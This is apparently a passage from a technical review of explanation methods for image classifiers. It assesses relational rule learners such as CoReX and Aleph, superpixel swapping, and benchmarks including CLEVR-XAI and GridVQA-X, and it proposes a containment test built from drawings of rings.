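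Each of the four data sets has two classes that are likely to share parts but differ in layout. Picasso contains faces whose eyes, nose and mouth are either in their normal places or scrambled. The other pairs are female and male faces (Adience), teapots and vases (from ImageNet), and cancerous and other colon tissue (PathMNIST). The tissue classifier was a ResNet-50 and the others were VGG-16 networks.

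Fidelity is the share of images on which the rules and the network give the same answer. With Aleph it ranged from 0.986 to 1.000. Finzel and colleagues also switched off filters inside the network. They first removed only the filters that CoReX had dropped as irrelevant, then also those that appeared in the rules:

| Classes | Fidelity | Network's F1 without irrelevant filters | F1 without the rules' filters as well |
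|---|---|---|---|
| Normal and scrambled faces | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.669 |
| Female and male faces | 0.998 | 0.871 | 0.808 |
| Cancerous and other tissue | 0.998 | 0.937 | 0.937 |
| Teapots and vases | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last row is for training images and the others are for test images. On scrambled faces, the rules clearly involve filters that the network depends on. For tissue and teapots, the network did equally well without the filters in the rules. The experiment also lacks a control that removes the same number of other relevant filters. Fidelity also varies with the rule learner, and a second system, Popper, reached only 0.85 to 0.89 on the scrambled faces.

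In a separate study, four people with experience in ornithology or birding ranked explanations for a network that classified similar birds. They preferred a heatmap combined with a rule to either one alone, and also rated official species descriptions highly. Their agreement was moderate for sparrows (Krippendorff's α of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement) and low for blackbirds (0.18). The ranking measures how useful the explanations seemed to these experts, but an explanation that matches a field guide could still misdescribe the network.

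### The case for rules

The main argument for such rules is that a heatmap can't express a relation, as with the teapots and vases. Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, give the example of a tower, with windows above each other, and a bungalow, with windows side by side. They point out that a heatmap also can't express absence, such as a person not holding a weapon.

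*Human-Centered Explanations* (Finzel, 2024) adds a medical example of a topological relation. Whether a colon tumour counts as stage 2 depends on whether it has grown into the muscle tissue. A doctor checking a network's answer needs to know where the tumour is in relation to the muscle, and a sentence can state this directly.

Rules also make odd behaviour easier to find. In the Adience images, Finzel and colleagues noticed a small group of faces that shared a rule about an artefact at the edge of the picture. When they excluded that concept, Aleph found new rules that covered all the earlier images except one outlier with the artefact. A man whom the network had misclassified as female matched none of the rules for "female". Rules can therefore help people inspect a network's errors, even if some of their relations don't describe the network's own computation.

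### Does the network use the relation in the rule?

CoReX computes its relations outside the network. A separate program fits the polygons and compares their positions, and Aleph chooses the comparisons that best predict the network's output. A successful rule therefore shows that a relation between relevance maps correlates with the output, but the output may depend on something else.

The rules for faces illustrate this. The largest group of faces classified as female shared the rule "eyes above a smiling mouth". Eyes are above the mouth in any upright face, so the order of the two can't separate women from men. The useful information is more likely to be the smile, or the relevance that the network assigned to it. In another set of rules, "male" follows both from concept 259 being above concept 417 and from it being below. (The published summary of these rules omits the signs of relevance,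 which may differ.)

CoReX can use topological relations, but its broadest rules don't contain any. Finzel and colleagues list the three broadest Aleph rules for each of ten experiments. Of these 30 rules, 29 state a direction and one states only that a concept is present.

High fidelity is also easier to reach than it may seem. The researchers learned separate rules for the training and test images, and the fidelity figures appear to measure agreement on the same images the rules were learned from. The rules can also use the sign of a concept's relevance, which CoReX calculates by working backwards from the network's output, so some information about the answer may enter the rules along with the concepts.

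Switching off filters doesn't settle the question either, because removing the filters for a nose removes the nose together with all its relations. A network that needed a nose anywhere in the picture would fail in the same way as one that needed it above the mouth. So this test doesn't establish Finzel and colleagues' conclusion that the spatial arrangement of concepts contributes to the network's performance. A better test would keep every feature and change only its position, as Farahat and colleagues did when they scrambled feature maps.

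### What the scrambled faces show

The Picasso faces come closer to such a test because both classes contain the same parts. Rabold and colleagues created them by covering the features of photographed faces with a skin-like texture and pasting in eyes, noses and mouths from other photographs. They retrained the last two convolutional layers or blocks and the fully connected layers of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNeXt-50 on 18,002 faces. All three networks classified more than 99% of the test faces correctly.

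To explain the networks, they trained small detectors on the internal activity to find eyes, noses and mouths. They recorded which parts were above, below, left or right of each other and passed these relations to Aleph. For VGG-16 and ResNeXt-50, Aleph produced the rule that an image is a face if the nose is above the mouth and some other part is above the nose. The rules for the three networks matched the networks' answers on 99.05% to 99.75% of the test faces.

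We can learn little from this agreement about how the networks work. If scrambled faces are made by rearranging two eyes, a nose and a mouth among the same four places, there are 12 possible arrangements, counting the eyes as identical. Only the normal face has the nose above the mouth with something above the nose. The rule therefore defines the class correctly, and it will agree with any accurate network, however that network reaches its answers.

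One alternative is absolute position. The parts are always pasted where a face normally has its features, so a network could check for a nose in the middle of the picture and a mouth near the bottom without comparing the two. Fully connected layers could learn this easily. Moving the whole face within the picture would help test this, since it changes every position but none of the relations.

In the later Picasso experiment, Finzel and colleagues left all of VGG-16's convolutional filters as ImageNet training had set them and retrained only the fully connected layers. The network reached a test F1 of 0.9924, so the last feature maps must hold enough information about the positions of facial features to separate normal faces from scrambled ones. Because the retrained layers act as a large probe, this is evidence that the arrangement can be decoded from features learned on photographs. It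 doesn't show that the original ImageNet classifier used it.

The polygons also cause a problem for enclosure. If CoReX fits a polygon to the outer edge of a ring, the polygon contains the dot even when the ring has a gap. If the polygon covers only the ink, the relation is "disjoint" even when the ring is closed. A doctor or an engineer couldn't determine from either polygon whether the dot is enclosed, although DE-9IM includes the relation "contains".

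### Swapping parts and asking again

An earlier method from the same group does change the relation. *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* (Rabold, Deininger and colleagues, 2019) combines LIME with Aleph. The program uses LIME to choose the most important superpixels and records their colours and relative positions. For each relation, it swaps the two superpixels in the image, runs the network on the result and notes whether the score is still at least 0.8. Aleph then learns a rule from the original image and the swapped ones.

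The test images were 32 pixels wide and divided into an 8 × 8 grid, with a few coloured squares on a red background. In the first task, a green square had to be to the left of a blue one. The network had two convolutional layers and no pooling, and it classified 93.5% of the validation images correctly. For one image, the swaps produced four negative examples. Aleph used these, two successful swaps and the original image to derive the rule "a green square is left of a blue square", which the researchers had used to make the images.

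The second task was harder. A tower had a blue square at the bottom, with a green and a cyan square stacked on it in either order. The network reached 98.7%, but the rules captured only part of the concept, because they are true of every tower but also of many stacks that aren't towers. With three superpixels, the rule was that the cyan square must be on top of another square. With four, it was that cyan must be above blue.

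Swapping superpixels can distinguish the containment detector from the co-presence detector, which hiding them cannot do. Exchanging the dot's superpixel with a blank one outside the ring changes only the arrangement, so the explanation is based on how the network responds when the relation changes.

However, the method depends on LIME to choose the right superpixels. LIME can do this for two or three coloured squares, but when a ring is split into many pieces, it may rank blank paper as highly as the ring. Superpixels are also difficult to swap in photographs, because their irregular outlines don't fit into each other's places. Rabold and colleagues suggest cutting out regions of a standard shape instead, but this would still leave visible edges, and the network's answer could change because of them.

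A swap can change more than one thing, even on a clean grid. Exchanging a green square on the left with a blue one on the right reverses their order, but it also moves green into the right half. A network that had learned "green in the left half" would therefore change its answer, just like one that had learned the relation. Moving both squares by the same amount would be a useful second test, because it changes their positions but keeps the relation the same.

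### Benchmarks with a known explanation

To test an explanation method, researchers need a network whose decision process they already know, or at least a task with a known correct explanation. *Kandinsky Patterns* (Müller and Holzinger, 2019) defines such tasks exactly. A Kandinsky figure is a square picture of simple shapes that don't overlap, and a Kandinsky pattern is the set of all figures for which a given statement is true. One pattern requires two separate pairs of objects. The objects in each pair have the same shape, but their colours must match in one pair and differ in the other.

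We can therefore check a proposed explanation by looking for counterexamples. The simpler statement "there are two pairs with matching shapes" is also true of figures in which both pairs match in colour. These almost correct figures show whether a person or program has found the full rule. Müller and Holzinger published three challenges of this kind without any results. Spatial statements may include "touching". Later work turned the patterns into classification tasks for networks, and *Learning Differentiable Logic Programs for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2023) provides its rule learner with relations for objects that are close together or on one line.

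*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) tests heatmaps on more realistic pictures, using 10,000 rendered scenes of three to ten objects each and questions that refer to particular objects. One part of the network compares every pair of cells in its last feature maps. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly and 93.3% of the complex ones, some of which involve spatial relations.

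For each question, the researchers marked the pixels of the objects it singles out, such as the grey cube in "How many objects are left of the grey cube?" A heatmap's mass accuracy is the share of its total relevance that falls on those pixels. These are the averages for five of the ten methods:

| Method | Simple questions | Complex questions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.82 |
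| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The scores for complex questions exclude questions about counting and any that the network answered incorrectly. Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on the simple questions, so the results are for each method at its best. They did not test LIME or SHAP.

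This design leaves the pictures unaltered, so no fill can mislead the network. But the marked pixels show only objects, not the relations between them. A heatmap could get a perfect score for a question about the sphere left of the cube by marking both objects, and it would look the same if the network had ignored the words "left of". The evaluation also assumes that a network with the right answer looked at the right objects. Arras and colleagues support this assumption with questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object itself, but that argument doesn't extend to relations.

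Explanations in words can state the relation. *CLEVR-X* (2022) adds such explanations to questions about the same kind of scene. According to *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), a program writes them from the full description of the scene, which guarantees that they describe the scene accurately. However, a network may have reached its answer in a different way from the one the explanation gives.

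### Two networks with different reasons

A more direct test compares two networks that give correct answers for different reasons. *GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, June 2026) trained such a pair with identical architectures. Both networks answer questions such as "Is there any red circle that is left of the blue pentagon?" about pictures of coloured shapes on a grid.

In the training set for the first network, other red circles appear in the wrong places, so the network has to check where each one is. When a question contains several relations, the program places decoys that satisfy all but one of them, so the network has to check every relation. In the second training set, no red circles appear outside the correct area, so the second network can ignore the pentagon and just look for red circles. Both networks reached almost perfect accuracy on their own data.

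A good explanation method should give different explanations for the two networks. Belsare and colleagues report that widely used methods failed to tell them apart. This is a stronger negative result than the calculations for the ring, because the task was easier. The second network doesn't need the pentagon, so even a map with one score per part could show the difference by scoring the pentagon high for the first network and low for the second. Such a map can't distinguish the containment detector from the co-presence detector in this way.

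The relations in GridVQA-X are directional. In a similar pair of networks for containment, one network would need training pictures with dots both inside and outside closed curves, and the other would need pictures with dots only inside them.

### Cues that change along with the relation

In any of these tests, moving an object changes its position as well as its relation to other objects. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) describes how misleading this can be. In the photographs it examined from a benchmark for "left of" and "right of", one object stays near the centre and the other moves from side to side. The side of the frame on which the moving object appeared gave the correct answer for 101 of 102 pairs of photographs. A probe could read left and right from the network's summary of these pictures, but it may have needed only the position of one object. In other pictures, where both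 objects moved between the same positions, the summary did not hold the direction of the relation.

The result can also depend on how a network was trained. In *RelateAnything* (2026), scores on a test of whether a model bases spatial relations on the picture ranged from 0.01 to 0.81 when only one learning rate changed, so a single trained network is weak evidence for a claim about its whole design. The same paper reports that a baseline given only the objects' bounding boxes, without the picture, scored 68.8 on a benchmark of spatial relations, which shows that a model can do fairly well using box positions alone.

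None of these benchmarks tests whether an explanation reports containment correctly. In a suitable set, each drawing could show two rings of the same size, one closed and one with a gap, and a dot in the middle of one of them. The answer is "yes" if the dot is in the closed ring. Every drawing has the same parts and the same number of pieces and holes. If the gap and the dot each appear equally often on the left and right in both classes, neither position alone gives the answer. A network could still memorise the combinations, so the final test should use new shapes and positions.

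Such drawings would also test the explanation. Suppose an exact containment detector receives a drawing with the dot in the closed ring. Occlusion with white fill gives the dot and every piece of that ring a score of 1. When the dot moves to the broken ring, the output and all the scores fall to 0. A detector that requires only a closed ring and a dot anywhere in the picture has the same map for the first drawing. But after the dot moves, its output is still 1, the closed ring keeps its scores, and the dot scores 1 in its new place.
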